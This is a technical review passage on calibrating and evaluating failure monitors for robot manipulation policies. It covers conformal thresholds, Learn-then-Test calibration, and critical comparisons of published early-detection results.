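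Adding up scores from the start of a rollout, as Agia and colleagues do, can greatly delay alarms. Suppose the normal score is 1 per call and the longest successful rollout lasts 40 calls, so the threshold is 40. If the score doubles after call 20, the total doesn't pass 40 until call 31. Adding up only the last five scores, with a threshold of 7, would raise the alarm at call 23. The running total also passes 40 at call 41 of any rollout still running, even if every score is normal.

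Römer and colleagues found that accumulation sometimes improved accuracy but delayed detection considerably. It worked much better on tasks where failed rollouts lasted much longer than successful ones, so they concluded that it detects failures mainly by their length.

However, a window works the same way as accumulation when the rollout is shorter than the window. The T-pushing task lasts at most 38 calls and the chair task at most 22, so a 50-call window never drops a score. FIPER's best version therefore partly accumulates scores from the start. It can still raise early alarms because its threshold also changes with time. For example, it compares the sum at call 5 with normal sums at call 5. The comparison in which accumulation looked slow used a constant threshold, which a sum that starts near zero takes a long time to reach.

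Another way to ignore spikes is to require several high scores in a row. The monitor of Ahmed and colleagues waits for three consecutive frames above the threshold, and one low score restarts the count. A team that uses such a rule should calibrate the threshold with the rule applied. With a three-frame rule, the team would take each successful rollout, find the lowest score in every window of three consecutive frames, and record the highest of those lows. Calibrating on single scores instead would set the threshold higher than necessary.

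### Both scores or either one

The next table shows FIPER's results when an alarm requires both scores to be high and when one high score is enough. The threshold is a constant, a conformal band or a separate value for each step ("per-step"). Alarm times are fractions of the maximum rollout length. The last column counts each missed failure as 1 and is calculated from the timestep-wise accuracy that Römer and colleagues report.

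| Rule | Threshold | Alarm time, caught failures | Failures caught | Successes left alone | Alarm time, misses as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Band | 0.47 | 72% | 84% | 0.60 |
| Both | Constant | 0.45 | 59% | 87% | 0.65 |
| Both | Per-step | 0.30 | 91% | 65% | 0.35 |
| Either | Band | 0.08 | 98% | 18% | 0.10 |
| Either | Constant | 0.20 | 93% | 43% | 0.25 |
| Either | Per-step | 0.02 | 100% | 5% | 0.03 |

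With a constant threshold, raising an alarm when either score indicates a failure, instead of requiring both, increases the share of failures caught from 59% to 93%, but also increases the false-alarm rate from 13% to 57%. Römer and colleagues suggest the "either" rule for robots whose failures could endanger people or damage expensive items.

Some of these versions are hardly better than chance. The "either" rule with a band interrupts 82% of successful rollouts. Stopping a random 82% of all attempts at the first step would give 0.18 in the last column, not far from the monitor's 0.10.

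FIPER raises an alarm only when both sums are high, so it raises none if a policy confidently does the wrong thing in an unfamiliar scene, where only the observation score rises. Both sums must also be high at the same call. A longer window makes this more likely when one score rises shortly before the other.

The results behind the average vary widely by task. With the "both" rule and a per-step threshold, FIPER raised no alarm in 93% of successful runs in the chair task but only 44% in the T-pushing task. Over the three simulated tasks, it caught 86% of failures and raised no alarm in 54% of successful runs.

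Combining the scores also changes the bound on false alarms. If each score has its own conformal threshold at level α, the "both" rule has a false-alarm rate of at most α, and usually less, because many successful rollouts that cross one threshold never cross the other at the same time. The "either" rule's rate can reach 2α. To bring the combined rate close to α, a team can merge the scores before calibrating. It divides each sum by its typical size in separate successful rollouts, keeps the smaller result for "both" or the larger for "either", and sets one threshold from the maximum of that merged score in each calibration rollout.

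### Constant, band or per-step threshold

Xu and colleagues, whose monitor is called FAIL-Detect, build their conformal band as follows:

1. Split the successful calibration rollouts into two groups.
2. From the first group, compute the average score μ(t) at each step t and a scale s(t) for the width of the band.
3. For each rollout in the second group, find the largest value of (score − μ(t)) / s(t) at any step.
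4. Take the conformal quantile k of these largest values, and use the threshold μ(t) + k × s(t).

A per-step threshold omits the third step, which provides the guarantee for whole rollouts. FIPER's main text describes this threshold as a quantile of the scores at each step, but its appendix defines it as the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. The multiple comes from the normal distribution and is 1.28 for α = 0.10. Either way, about 10% of successful rollouts may exceed the threshold at any one step, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows over a rollout, as in the earlier 80-call example.

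A band and a per-step threshold can differ only in how many standard deviations they are above the mean. *Foresight* (2026), which describes a failure detector for long manipulation tasks, scales its band by the standard deviation at each step, so both thresholds have the form μ(t) + k × σ(t). Suppose the mean at some step is 5 and the standard deviation is 1. At α = 0.10, k is 1.28 for the per-step threshold, which is therefore 6.28. If the conformal quantile of the largest deviations is 2.6, then k is 2.6 for the band, and its threshold is 7.6.

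Much of the per-step threshold's advantage in the FIPER results may therefore come from its being lower rather than better shaped. Römer and colleagues argue that conformal thresholds are more suitable for detecting failures than for predicting them. But they tested α only up to 0.10, and a larger α would also make the band raise alarms earlier. A fair comparison would give both thresholds the same false-alarm rate, but in their results the rate was 16% for the band and 35% for the per-step threshold.

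The band also needs more data, because only the second group of rollouts counts toward the rank rule. If a team splits ten rollouts evenly, the second group has five, and the smallest α it can support is 1/6, or about 17%. In five of the eight real-robot calibrations by Xu and colleagues, the second group had fewer than the 19 rollouts that their α of 0.05 requires. They also found that changing α between 0.01 and 0.10 had less effect on real robots than in simulation, since several values of α select the same threshold when there are few rollouts.

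Xu and colleagues tested a time-varying band in place of the constant threshold for the disagreement score of Agia and colleagues. They used four simulated tasks, each with the usual camera view and again with a camera that moved during the rollout. Times are in steps.

| Task | Average successful rollout | Alarm, constant | Alarm, time-varying | Weighted accuracy, constant → time-varying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
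| Nut onto a rod | 151 | 352 | 119 | 0.38 → 0.76 |
| Nut, camera moved | 195 | 373 | 118 | 0.63 → 0.64 |
| Hammer handover | 469 | 655 | 313 | 0.43 → 0.45 |
| Hammer, camera moved | 484 | 638 | 241 | 0.72 → 0.46 |
| Frame assembly | 480 | 662 | 295 | 0.26 → 0.37 |
| Frame, camera moved | 505 | 675 | 304 | 0.47 → 0.50 |
| Can into a bin | 116 | 384 | 306 | 0.31 → 0.22 |
| Can, camera moved | 116 | 386 | 208 | 0.26 → 0.05 |

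Alarms came earlier in all eight settings. In six of them, the average alarm moved from after the point when a typical successful run ends to before that point. Weighted accuracy rose in five settings and fell in three, sharply in two of those.

This is good evidence that a constant threshold made that score slow to flag failures, but weaker evidence that the time-varying one is better overall. Weighted accuracy uses the policy's success rate as the weight on the share of failures caught, and its failure rate as the weight on the share of successes left alone. For a policy that succeeds 90% of the time, catching failures counts nine times as much as avoiding false alarms. Xu and colleagues do not give the false-alarm rate of the time-varying version, so it may have raised some alarms earlier by interrupting more successes.

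A constant threshold also avoids the timing problem mentioned earlier, that successful rollouts may reach the same phase of a task at different times. Römer and colleagues recommend considering one for tasks that a robot can complete with varied timing.

### Why false alarms exceed α

Römer and colleagues averaged their results over values of α with a mean of 5.5%, so the "both" rule with a conformal threshold should have interrupted at most about 5.5% of successful runs. It interrupted 13% with a constant threshold and 16% with a band. The "either" rule should have interrupted fewer than 11%, but it interrupted 57% with a constant threshold.

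One reason is that the calibration rollouts came from ordinary scenes, while many successful test rollouts came from altered ones, such as scenes with blocks of a different size or boxes in new places. Altered scenes accounted for about two thirds of the successful test rollouts in the sorting and stacking tasks and all of them in the real-robot tasks. These rollouts are not exchangeable with the calibration set, so the conformal bound does not apply to them.

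A second reason is that the observation network was trained on the same rollouts used to set its threshold. A network usually reproduces its training examples better than new ones, so the calibration scores, and therefore the threshold, were probably too low. Römer and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee strictly requires separate rollouts, and suggest that separating the two sets and collecting more rollouts could reduce the excess.

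A threshold calibrated on normal scenes can produce many false alarms when the scene changes. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, tested several scores, including FIPER's two, with a constant conformal threshold at α = 0.10. On the T-pushing task without scene changes, each of FIPER's scores interrupted 14% of successful runs. On household tasks with changed camera views, after calibration with the normal views, the observation score interrupted 78% and the action score 26%. The tasks and policies also differed, but the gap between the two scores on the household tasks suggests that changing only the view increases false alarms far more for observation-based scores than for action-based ones.

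Their own score measures how differently two separately trained copies of the policy would turn the same random noise into actions. Averaged over all their tests, it raised no alarm on 81% of successful runs, compared with 54% for FIPER's observation score. Its balanced accuracy was 72%, and the best alternative reached 64%. The second copy added 89 milliseconds to a 170-millisecond policy call. Using four copies raised balanced accuracy on the real robot from 73% to 78% but added 251 milliseconds. A team can therefore use more computing time to get a better score instead of accepting more false alarms.

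The Technical University of Munich's *"Self-reflective" robot recognizes its limitations* (November 2026) announced a robot that stops and waits for help when it is unsure. The researchers then retrain it on the situations where it was uncertain, which reduces the training it needs by up to 20%. The announcement includes no alarm times or false-alarm rates.

### An order for tuning

In the FIPER experiments, raising α caught more failures and interrupted more successes, and the two effects largely cancelled out in the overall accuracy. Changing α only moves a monitor along its trade between early alarms and false alarms, whereas the other settings can improve the trade itself. It therefore makes sense to choose α last:

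1. **Divide the rollouts.** Use separate rollouts to train the score, tune the settings, calibrate the threshold and test the result. The tuning and test sets need failures as well as successes. The calibration successes should come from the conditions the robot will actually face, including altered scenes.
2. **Choose the combination.** Require both scores if each raises many false alarms on its own and the failures that matter raise both. Accept either if important failures raise only one.
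3. **Choose a window for each score.** Start with one call and lengthen the window until isolated spikes no longer cause most of the false alarms. Stop earlier if the added delay would use up the time needed to respond, and check whether the window is longer than a typical rollout.
4. **Choose the shape of the threshold.** Use a constant if successful rollouts vary in their timing. Try a band if they follow a similar schedule, especially if the score starts low and builds up, and if there are enough rollouts to split.
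5. **Set α and calibrate.** Compute the final threshold from whole successful rollouts, with the chosen combination and window already in place. Any later change to those settings requires a new calibration.

In steps 2 to 4, the team should compare the options at the same false-alarm rate on the tuning rollouts.

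## Calibrating false alarms and timely alarms together

If the calibration set includes successful rollouts and failed ones with onset labels, a team can look for a threshold that meets two targets, such as false alarms in at most 20% of successes and timely alarms in at least 35% of failures. Sometimes no threshold meets both, and it is better to learn that before deployment.

### Earlier bounds on missed failures

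Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, trained failure predictors with bounds on both errors, for a drone avoiding obstacles and a robot arm grasping mugs. An alarm counted as correct only if it came before the failure. They used PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the error of a predictor whose network weights are drawn at random from a learned distribution. With N training environments, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

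true error ≤ training error + √[(KL + ln(2√N / δ)) / (2N)]

KL measures how far training moved the distribution of weights from a starting distribution chosen beforehand. The bound covers both network training and the choice of threshold, but it needs a lot of data. With δ = 0.1 and KL at zero, the added term is 12 percentage points for 180 environments and 2 points for 10,000. For the drone, Farid and colleagues used 10,000 simulated environments, plus another 10,000 to choose the starting distribution. In one setting, the bound on the share of wrong predictions was 12.8%, and the measured share in new simulated environments was 10.1%.

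A bound on the overall error can hide missed failures. In an example by Farid and colleagues, 12.5% of attempts fail, and the predictor with the lowest overall error, also 12.5%, never predicts a failure. They therefore derived separate bounds for false alarms and missed failures. In 30 flights with a real drone, their predictors caught all 11 failures in time and raised false alarms in 3 of the other 19 flights.

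Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) showed in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* that conformal prediction can bound missed failures with far fewer examples. Their method sets a warning threshold using only examples of danger. To apply this to a failure monitor, a team would find the highest score up to onset in each failed rollout and use the lowest of these peaks as the threshold. With 19 failures, there is a 1 in 20 chance that a twentieth has a lower peak, so on average at most 5% of failures go without a timely alarm.

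The drawback is more false alarms, since a single failure with a weak signal lowers the threshold for every attempt. The problem is worst when there are few failures to learn from. Luo and colleagues prove that with T past failures and a limit of ε on the miss rate, a rule based only on how a new score ranks among the scores from those failures has a false-alarm rate of at least 1 − (T + 1)ε. With nine failures and a 5% limit, a monitor using such a rule would interrupt at least half of all safe attempts.

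This bound, like the conformal bound on false alarms, holds only on average over calibration sets. Farid and colleagues tested this on their simple example with a 5% limit on missed failures. The average miss rate stayed within the limit, but many individual predictors exceeded it.

Angelopoulos and colleagues describe how much the true error rate varies between calibration sets. This variation shrinks only with the square root of the number of rollouts. Their result implies that with 80 successful rollouts and α = 0.20, the true false-alarm rate exceeds 20% for about 46% of calibration sets.

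### Testing each candidate threshold

Learn-then-Test gives a team much more confidence in the specific threshold it will use. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method for machine-learning models in general. The method assumes that every candidate threshold is unacceptable and accepts one only if the calibration data would be very unlikely if that threshold were unacceptable.

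Podolinsky and colleagues use it to calibrate VLA-TuG. The user chooses α, as before, and also β, the lowest acceptable early detection rate. The procedure is as follows:

1. List 181 candidate thresholds, from almost 0 to almost 1.
2. For each candidate, count the calibration successes with a false alarm. Compute the probability of a count this low or lower if the true false-alarm rate were α. This is the first p-value.
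3. Count the calibration failures with no alarm at or before onset. Compute the probability of a count this low or lower if the true share of such failures were 1 − β. This is the second p-value.
4. Keep the larger of the two p-values.
5. Begin at 40 different places in the list. From each one, accept the candidate if its p-value is at most 0.0025, move to the next higher threshold and stop at the first candidate that does not pass.
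6. From all the accepted candidates, use the one with the highest early detection rate on the calibration set. If there are none, abstain, which means returning no threshold.

Both p-values are exact when the rollouts are independent, because each count then follows a binomial distribution. Using the larger p-value means a candidate passes only with good evidence that it meets both targets. *Safe to Stop?* (2026) uses the same rule for medical AI agents that must make few diagnostic errors but still handle enough patients without help.

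The level is as strict as 0.0025 because bad thresholds have many chances to pass by luck. It is the total allowance, δ = 0.1, divided equally among the 40 starts. It needs no further division within a sequence, because later bad thresholds are tested only if the first one passes.

A single start would allow the much looser level of 0.1, but the team would have to guess where to begin. Low thresholds cause too many false alarms and high ones too many late alarms, so any acceptable candidates are somewhere in the middle of the list. A sequence that began at either end would usually stop immediately.

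If future rollouts come from the same conditions as the calibration set, there is at least a 90% chance that every accepted threshold meets both targets. The team can therefore choose any of them in the last step. The test assumes independent rollouts, a stronger condition than exchangeability.

An experiment outside robotics shows why it matters to correct for the number of candidate thresholds. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) tested ways to choose a threshold for silencing intensive-care alarms, with the risk limited to 5%. When the largest threshold that met the limit on the calibration data was chosen, the risk on new data exceeded 5% in two thirds of runs. With an exact test of each candidate but no correction, it exceeded 5% in 3 of the 14 runs that returned a threshold. Learn-then-Test never exceeded the limit. With a stronger model and more calibration data, however, every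 method stayed within limits of 2% and above, so the correction matters most when data are scarce.

### Six false alarms in 80 successes

Suppose the calibration set has 80 successes and the false-alarm target is 20%. A threshold with a true false-alarm rate of exactly 20% would produce 16 false alarms on average. The chance of six or fewer would be 0.0018, and the chance of seven or fewer would be 0.0053. The cutoff is 0.0025, so a candidate threshold passes only if it produces at most six false alarms.

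The table compares this with other ways of setting the threshold at the same 20% target.

| Method | False alarms allowed in 80 successes |
|---|---|
| Conformal threshold | 15 |
| Exact test of one threshold chosen in advance, at level 0.1 | 10 |
| Learn-then-Test with 40 starts, at level 0.0025 | 6 |
| Exact test of all 181 candidates, at level 0.1/181 | 5 |

Six in 80 is 7.5%, so the false-alarm rate in use usually ends up well below the 20% target. A threshold with a true rate of 5% would pass the false-alarm test about 89% of the time, and one with a true rate of 10% about 30% of the time. The gap narrows with more data. With 800 successes, a candidate threshold could pass with up to 128 false alarms, or 16%.

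The test for timely alarms needs a similar margin. With 100 failures, at least 50 must trigger an alarm by onset to support an early-detection target of 35%.

### Results over 14 runs

Podolinsky and colleagues calibrated VLA-TuG this way in 14 runs on LIBERO-X. Each run's calibration set had 66 to 90 successes and 92 to 120 failures. For each false-alarm target, they looked for the highest early-detection target that passed in at least half of the runs.

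At a false-alarm target of 10%, no early-detection target passed in any of the 14 runs. This isn't surprising, because the test then allows only one false alarm in 80 successes, and even the lowest early-detection target tried, 10%, requires timely alarms in 20 of 100 failures. At a false-alarm target of 20%, an early-detection target of 35% passed in seven runs. At a false-alarm target of 50%, an early-detection target of 65% passed in ten.

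The next table compares the calibration methods at the 20% false-alarm target, all using VLA-TuG's scores. The Learn-then-Test rows cover only the seven runs in which that method returned a threshold.

| Tasks | Calibration | Average false-alarm rate | Runs within the 20% target | Average early detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Learn-then-Test | 10.4% | 7 of 7 | 58.1% |
| Familiar | Constant conformal threshold | 19.2% | 8 of 14 | 72.9% |
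| Familiar | Conformal band | 18.0% | 11 of 14 | 54.4% |
| New | Learn-then-Test | 15.5% | 5 of 7 | 37.0% |
| New | Constant conformal threshold | 37.2% | 3 of 14 | 61.8% |
| New | Conformal band | 30.7% | 3 of 14 | 47.0% |

On familiar tasks, the constant conformal threshold gave a false-alarm rate above the target in six of 14 runs. This is roughly consistent with the theory, since the average rate was within the target and nearly half of all calibration sets should give a true rate above it. The constant threshold was lower than the Learn-then-Test threshold, so it also caught more failures early.

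Learn-then-Test did not make the monitor better at distinguishing failures from successes. With α = 0.10 instead of 0.20, the constant conformal threshold had a false-alarm rate of 9.3% and an early detection rate of 53.4% on familiar tasks, and 15.6% and 35.3% on new tasks. These rates are close to the Learn-then-Test results at the 20% target, so most of that method's better record on new tasks probably comes from its stricter threshold. Choosing a smaller α can give a similar threshold, but it doesn't guarantee timely alarms.

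The comparison may also favor Learn-then-Test because it leaves out the seven runs where the method abstained. The monitor's scores probably separated failures from successes less well in those runs.

Abstaining is useful because the team learns before deployment that its evidence does not support the targets. A threshold that meets them may still exist, since the calibration set may be too small to show it. If the team tries many pairs of targets and keeps the most demanding pair that passes, the 90% guarantee does not apply, because it covers only targets chosen in advance.

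### The probability that an alarm is true

With a limit on both errors, a team can also work out how much to trust an alarm. Let π be the share of attempts that fail. Podolinsky and colleagues use Bayes' rule to derive a lower bound:

Pr(failure, given an alarm) ≥ πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α)

Suppose a policy fails in 10% of its attempts, and the monitor meets the targets of α = 0.20 and β = 0.35. In 1,000 attempts, at least 35 of the 100 failures and at most 180 of the 900 successes trigger an alarm. At least 35 / (35 + 180) = 16.3% of alarms therefore come from failed attempts, so in the worst case about five in six alarms are false.

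The same targets gave a much higher bound, 70.7%, on LIBERO-X, where about 58% of attempts failed. On familiar tasks there, 89.7% of alarms were true. Most of the difference between 16.3% and 70.7% comes from how often the policy fails rather than from the monitor, so a figure from a benchmark with many failures is little help in predicting what share of alarms would be true for a reliable policy.

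If 10% of attempts fail and β is 0.35, the false-alarm target would have to be 3.9% or lower to guarantee that at least half of all alarms are true. With 40 starts, supporting that target requires at least 152 successes with no false alarms.

A true alarm here is any alarm on an attempt that eventually fails, so it may still come too late. The bound also requires a reasonable estimate of π. On new tasks, the share of true alarms was at or above the bound in 70% to 100% of runs, depending on the targets. Most shortfalls happened because the failure rate on the new tasks differed from the rate in the calibration set.

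### How many failures to collect

The next table gives the smallest calibration set that can support a given limit on one type of error. Its size is measured in successful runs for a limit on false alarms, and in failed runs for a limit on missed or late alarms. The last two columns assume that the monitor makes no errors on the calibration set, so real monitors usually need more runs.

| Highest acceptable error rate | Conformal bound, on average | One threshold chosen in advance, 90% confidence | Learn-then-Test with 40 starts |
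|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 11 | 27 |
| 10% | 9 | 22 | 57 |
| 5% | 19 | 45 | 117 |
| 1% | 99 | 230 | 597 |

Luo and colleagues argue that a conformal bound needs about 1/ε examples, while a high-confidence bound needs a number proportional to 1/ε². For ε = 0.05 and 90% confidence, the general inequality they use for the comparison requires 461 failures, but the exact binomial test requires only 45 if the monitor misses none of them. The high-confidence bound therefore needs far fewer failures than their comparison suggests when the true error rate is far below ε. When the rate is close to ε, the exact test also needs a large sample.

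Podolinsky and colleagues had too little real-robot data for this method. With only 12 to 14 successes for calibration, even a monitor with no false alarms could not support a false-alarm target of 30%, since the p-value for 14 successes would be 0.7¹⁴ = 0.007. They therefore tested the joint guarantee only in simulation.

The better the policy, the longer it takes to collect failures. A team needs at least 57 failures to support an early-detection target of 90%. A policy that fails 10% of the time would produce them in about 570 attempts. Farid and colleagues acknowledge that their approach, like other statistical ones, struggles with a policy that succeeds 99.9% of the time. Such a policy would need about 57,000 attempts to produce 57 failures, which would take about 40 days of nonstop operation if each attempt lasted one minute.

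A team can produce failures faster by making the task harder. For LIBERO-10, Podolinsky and colleagues blocked part of the camera's view in half the attempts because their policies rarely failed otherwise. But failures caused by a blocked camera may look different from those in normal use, and a guarantee based on them applies only to similar conditions.

### New tasks, wrong onsets and rare hazards

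The joint guarantee does not extend to new tasks. With the false-alarm target set at 20%, only four of the seven runs met the 35% early-detection target on new tasks. Some runs also shared new tasks, so the seven runs provide less evidence than they would if each had used different ones.

One possible remedy is to include altered scenes in the calibration set. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added distractor objects and reworded instructions, then reran the policy. They do not assume that the altered rollouts are exchangeable with the originals. On a real robot running π0, adding such rollouts only to the calibration set raised the monitor's average F1 from 0.41 to 0.45. Flagging every attempt would have scored 0.73, so the monitor was still far from useful by that measure.

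The guarantee of timely alarms also depends on the onset labels, and late labels weaken it because alarms raised after the mistake can count as timely. Suppose 50 of 100 failures appear to trigger a timely alarm, just enough to support a target of 35%. If ten of those alarms came after the mistake, the correct count is 40, which supports a target of only about 25%. Labels that are too early make some timely alarms count as late, which can make the method abstain unnecessarily. Collecting more rollouts does not correct labels that are consistently early or late.

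Finally, the early detection rate averages over all kinds of failure, so a monitor can reach the required rate by catching frequent harmless failures while missing rare dangerous ones. Suppose 95 of 100 calibration failures are wrong-object mistakes and five are collisions. A monitor that catches 50 of the wrong-object mistakes in time and none of the collisions still meets a 35% requirement.

A separate target for each kind of failure would prevent this, but it requires enough examples of each. On LIBERO-X, failures in which the robot dropped, knocked over or pushed away an object made up 10.8% of all failures, or about 11 in a typical calibration set. Even if the monitor detected all 11 in time, the highest early-detection target they could support at the 0.0025 level would be 58%.

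*Conditional Validity for Adaptive Modality Acquisition* (2026) shows that such a division can sharply reduce how many cases a system answers. The system chooses which data sources to consult and may decline to answer. On the paper's smallest dataset, requiring the error limit to hold for seven groups of cases at once cut the share of cases answered from 33.5% to 1.0%. For collisions and other rare hazards, a team would need to stage many more failures, preferably in simulation, or rely on physical limits.

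## Judging published claims of early detection

Most recent papers on failure monitors report earlier or more accurate alarms than competing monitors give. These claims are hard to compare because the papers test different policies on different tasks and define an early alarm differently. Of the papers in the table below, only the one by Podolinsky and colleagues checked whether each alarm came by the labeled onset in the same rollout. Some monitors did much worse on that test than in the papers that introduced them.

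### Early compared with what?

| Paper | Policies and tasks | False-alarm setting | Alarm time compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SAFE* | OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST; two simulated benchmarks and real robots | Conformal band at a chosen α | Onset, in aggregate | AUROC of 0.78 over whole rollouts on new tasks |
| *ActProbe* | OpenVLA, π0, π0.5 and GR00T; two simulated benchmarks, 24 real attempts | α from 0.02 to 0.95, with 0.15 as the default | Time limit | AUROC of 0.74 over the first quarter of rollouts on new tasks |
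| Seligmann and colleagues | π0.5 and X-VLA; LIBERO-Plus and six real tasks | All thresholds, plus α = 0.05 | Time limit | AUCPDT on LIBERO-Plus of 0.18 (X-VLA) and 0.47 (π0.5) |
| *FailureSpot* | π0, π0-FAST and OpenVLA; LIBERO-10 | α from 0.02 to 0.90 | Average onset | Step-level AUROC on new tasks of 0.91, 0.86 and 0.63 |
| Podolinsky and colleagues | π0.5 and GR00T; LIBERO-10, LIBERO-X and eight real tasks | False-alarm rates from 0 to 40% | Onset in the same rollout | Early-detection area on new tasks of 25.8 to 47.9 |

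The results in the last column measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the monitors. *ActProbe* states that its alarms come before a failure becomes visible, but its experiments have no onset labels. Its alarm times therefore show how long before the time limit an alarm comes, but not whether it comes before the mistake. The same is true of VLA-FAIL, the monitor from Seligmann and colleagues.

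How accurately a method classifies whole rollouts is a poor guide to how quickly it detects failures. On a real task with cups, run with the policy X-VLA, the disagreement score STAC had a larger area under the precision-recall curve than VLA-FAIL (0.98 vs. 0.93) but was much slower to detect failures (AUCPDT of 0.42 vs. 0.28, where lower is better).

Agia and colleagues introduced STAC in 2024 as part of their Sentinel system. Sentinel is now mainly of historical interest, but later papers still compare their methods with STAC.

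*FailureSpot* describes two other monitors from 2026. *Foresight* looks for signs of failure in the internal state of a world model. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, by Park and colleagues, uses only the final outcome of each rollout to learn which parts of it show signs of failure. Its main accuracy results, according to *FailureSpot*, are for whole rollouts, so they don't show how early its alarms come. Podolinsky and colleagues tested neither monitor.

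### Six monitors on the same onset labels

The next table gives the early-detection area for six of the nine monitors that Podolinsky and colleagues compared. The area is the average early detection rate over false-alarm rates up to 40%. "Familiar" means new attempts at tasks used in training. The figure after ± is the standard deviation across data splits.

| Setting | Tasks | VLA-TuG | SAFE-LSTM | SAFE-MLP | FailureSpot | STAC | ActProbe |
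|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, π0.5 | familiar | 75.1 ± 12.5 | 75.5 ± 13.4 | 74.1 ± 2.0 | 61.9 ± 3.0 | 33.8 ± 5.1 | 39.3 ± 11.3 |
| | new | 47.9 ± 20.9 | 34.9 ± 3.5 | 39.9 ± 15.1 | 36.2 ± 21.0 | 36.4 ± 5.3 | 26.7 ± 2.6 |
| LIBERO-10, GR00T | familiar | 70.5 ± 10.4 | 74.1 ± 13.0 | 62.9 ± 18.2 | 36.9 ± 19.8 | 24.2 ± 7.5 | 32.4 ± 16.8 |
| | new | 47.4 ± 13.5 | 51.2 ± 8.4 | 39.2 ± 9.4 | 44.7 ± 18.6 | 17.5 ± 9.8 | 30.1 ± 9.3 |
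| LIBERO-X, new tasks | familiar | 67.9 ± 5.0 | 64.6 ± 3.5 | 59.3 ± 2.0 | 26.3 ± 2.1 | 21.0 ± 2.3 | 12.6 ± 4.2 |
| | new | 40.2 ± 1.2 | 40.4 ± 2.3 | 42.3 ± 2.9 | 20.4 ± 1.2 | 28.0 ± 0.1 | 22.7 ± 4.6 |
| LIBERO-X, new combinations | familiar | 67.0 ± 6.6 | 64.7 ± 7.4 | 53.7 ± 2.4 | 28.0 ± 2.5 | 25.6 ± 3.7 | 11.9 ± 3.1 |
| | new | 47.0 ± 0.6 | 41.2 ± 7.1 | 46.2 ± 2.3 | 26.2 ± 5.6 | 28.7 ± 0.3 | 13.9 ± 1.5 |
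| LIBERO-X, new skills | familiar | 67.8 ± 4.8 | 62.5 ± 2.4 | 56.8 ± 6.0 | 30.4 ± 3.4 | 24.6 ± 5.0 | 20.3 ± 9.4 |
| | new | 39.0 ± 7.0 | 30.1 ± 8.5 | 23.5 ± 12.4 | 19.6 ± 7.9 | 21.5 ± 8.0 | 13.6 ± 7.1 |
| Real robot | familiar | 47.6 ± 10.9 | 44.5 ± 13.5 | 40.1 ± 15.9 | – | – | – |
| | new | 25.8 ± 11.6 | 25.1 ± 18.8 | 20.2 ± 16.6 | – | – | – |

The monitors with the best results on familiar tasks lost much of their early warning on new ones. VLA-TuG's area fell by 20 to 29 points across the six settings, and both SAFE monitors also got worse in all of them. The feature-comparison monitor described earlier had the highest score on familiar tasks, 85.7, but scored 40.2 on new tasks in the same setting. STAC's scores never changed by more than seven points, probably because it isn't trained on any tasks, but they were low throughout.

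VLA-TuG had the highest score on new tasks in four of the six settings. SAFE-LSTM scored highest on LIBERO-10 with GR00T, and SAFE-MLP scored highest on new LIBERO-X tasks.

### How large the leads are

The size of a reported lead depends on which baseline a paper chooses for the comparison. Podolinsky and colleagues treat SAFE-LSTM as the strongest learned baseline and report that VLA-TuG beats it by 14% on new combinations. But SAFE-MLP did better than SAFE-LSTM there, and VLA-TuG beats SAFE-MLP by only 0.8 points. On the real robot, VLA-TuG leads SAFE-LSTM by only 0.7 points. On LIBERO-10 with π0.5, it leads the next-best method by 7.7 points, but its standard deviation is 20.9.

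The best evidence for VLA-TuG is its result on new skills, where it scored an average of 8.9 points more than SAFE-LSTM across eight runs, each with a different skill held out. The paper's headline figure of "up to 30%" comes from this result.

The small standard deviations for new tasks and new combinations make the evidence look stronger than it is. All three runs in each setting used the same held-out tasks, so a value such as ± 0.6 reflects changes in the training data and the network's starting weights. It doesn't measure how much the result would change with different tasks.

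Some of VLA-TuG's design seems unnecessary for early warning. Besides the failure score, its network has one output that predicts the type of failure and another that matches a short description of the robot's current action. Removing both raised the area on new tasks in four of the five simulated settings. On LIBERO-10 with GR00T, it rose from 47.4 to 55.1, which would have put VLA-TuG ahead of SAFE-LSTM. These results suggest that the timing results come from the rest of the design, such as training only on steps up to the onset. They don't prove that the extra outputs do harm, because most of the changes are within the variation between splits.

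*ActProbe* has a similar problem with its choice of baseline. Its average AUROC over the first quarter of each rollout on new tasks was 9 points higher than SAFE-MLP's, but another baseline came closer in three of the four settings. ActProbe's lead over the closest baseline in each setting averaged 3.8 points, and was only 0.7 points with π0.5.

Much of ActProbe's performance also seems to come from the written instruction. On five categories of household tasks with GR00T, its average AUROC was 0.77 with the correct instruction and 0.67 without one, close to SAFE-MLP's 0.66. This test does not show how much of the gain comes from simply recognizing hard tasks.

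ActProbe ended attempts that seemed likely to fail and started new ones, which let a policy learning by trial and error reach the usual success rate with 2.9 times fewer simulated steps. However, in the training setup used for comparison, a simulated robot sat idle after each early success. Part of the saving therefore came from restarting immediately after successes, which needs no monitor.

### The same monitor in different papers

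*FailureSpot* reran two earlier monitors on LIBERO-10 with the policies used in their original papers. The table shows each monitor's AUROC over whole rollouts on new tasks.

| Monitor and policy | Original paper | *FailureSpot* rerun |
|---|---|---|
| ActProbe, OpenVLA | 0.991 | 0.585 |
| ActProbe, π0 | 0.879 | 0.695 |
| SAFE-MLP, OpenVLA | 0.735 | 0.545 |
| SAFE-MLP, π0-FAST | 0.804 | 0.695 |
| SAFE-MLP, π0 | 0.733 | 0.677 |

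All five scores fell, and ActProbe went from nearly perfect to not much better than chance with OpenVLA. The amount of training data probably explains part of the drop. In *FailureSpot*, the monitors learned from 90 rollouts of three tasks. π0 failed in 18.6% of its attempts, so 90 rollouts would include only about 17 failures. The original papers trained on seven of the ten tasks and held out the other three.

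Rollout length may explain more of ActProbe's drop. ActProbe takes the elapsed share of the time limit as one of its inputs, and that input alone can separate most failed attempts from successful ones over whole rollouts. Any difference in how the two papers recorded or cut their rollouts could therefore change the result a great deal.

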